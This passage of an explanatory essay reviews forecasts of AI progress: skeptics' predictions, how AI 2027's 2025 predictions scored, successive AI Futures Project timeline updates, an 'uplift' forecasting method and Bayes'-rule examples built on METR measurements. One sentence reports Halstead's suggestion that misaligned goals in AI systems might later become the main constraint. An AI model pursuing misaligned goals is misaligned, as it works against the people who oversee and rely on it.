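FutureSearch's estimate of 2033 was a moderate alternative, but some skeptics went much further. One critic of AI 2027 predicted that by the end of 2027, people would broadly agree that language models had reached a plateau, and AI would still produce no important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. The critic argued that these models are good at recall and step-by-step logic but can't make the unconscious connections that lead to new ideas. With a year to go, there is no sign of the plateau, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 count against the prediction about breakthroughs unless one excludes mathematics.

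Another skeptic put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000, partly because no language model had ever produced a correct new idea in any field. That stopped being true with the proofs of 2026. But even if those proofs were 20 times as likely in a world heading for AGI by 2032 as in one that wasn't, Bayes' rule would raise a 0.1% estimate only to about 2%. Events will hardly change a forecast that starts that low, so the starting figure needs much stronger support than a list of unsolved problems.

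### How the early predictions scored

In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace predicted in their AI 2027 story. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75%, but almost half of the predictions were about computing power, so they averaged by category instead.

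AI 2027's forecasts varied widely in accuracy. The scenario had the best score on SWE-Bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion forecast. Coding time horizons were on pace with a typical run of the original forecasting model, but well behind an incorrectly drawn graph that the forecasters had shared widely.

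An outside reviewer got a similar result. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) lists 53 predictions, 44 of which could be tested so far. It rates 27 of those 44 (61%) as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track.

AI 2027 also correctly predicted that the agents of 2025 would be impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice, and that people would share funny accounts of their failures. An agent stuck on a drop-down menu in 2025 was therefore very weak evidence against the forecast, because both its authors and its critics expected such failures. The slow progress on SWE-Bench Verified was better evidence, since AI 2027 had predicted faster progress.

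### Later, then much sooner

By then the group had already moved its dates back. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model had, mainly because the group now expected AI to help less with AI development before that point. In HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which draws on a story in The Guardian, the risk expert Malcolm Murray says many people had pushed back their dates as they realized how uneven AI's performance was. This engineering objection had changed some forecasters' minds.

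AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) soon moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to code.

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
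| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, introduced a method that forecasts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and needs no list of gaps. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was about 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. Growing the excess from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. If uplift were actually 1.2, the top of the range that METR measured in a study of programmers, the date would be only about a year later.

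This method has the advantage that an unsolved problem affects the forecast only to the extent that it makes AI less useful, so forecasters don't have to guess how many months each problem adds. Its weakness is that a problem may do little harm now but a lot later, when AI has taken over all the easier work. Halstead himself suggested that poor judgment or misaligned goals might then become the main constraint.

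Halstead and Lifland also allowed for mistakes they had not found. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, and he lowered it to 60%. Lifland made a similar adjustment in 2025, choosing a median of 2030 although his model's output was December 2028. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he now thinks the later date looks more accurate. Such an adjustment is a reasonable way to treat problems that nobody has thought of yet.

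The sharpest change came on November 10, 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance by November.

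The update's authors all now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on these AIs for research than on the best human team working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

Bayes' rule helps to explain such a large change. Suppose somebody thought this milestone had a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and that a speed-up of 1.7 had a 40% chance of occurring if the milestone was going to arrive by then and a 4% chance if it wasn't. Observing that speed-up would raise the estimate to 81%. But this result depends heavily on how far one trusts a single measurement by METR, which would not have been surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If there were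 a 20% chance of getting such a high figure by mistake when the true one was lower, the estimate would rise only to 49%.

Another measurement points to slower progress. According to the AI Futures Project's February review, a typical run of the original forecasting model at the pace of AI 2027 had coding agents succeeding 80% of the time on tasks of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. METR's November figure for public models was up to 27 hours, at only 50% success. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the new tasks are harder and companies have better models they haven't released. But these differences probably don't explain all of it, and a skeptic could reasonably give the gap more weight than an estimate of how fast one company is moving.
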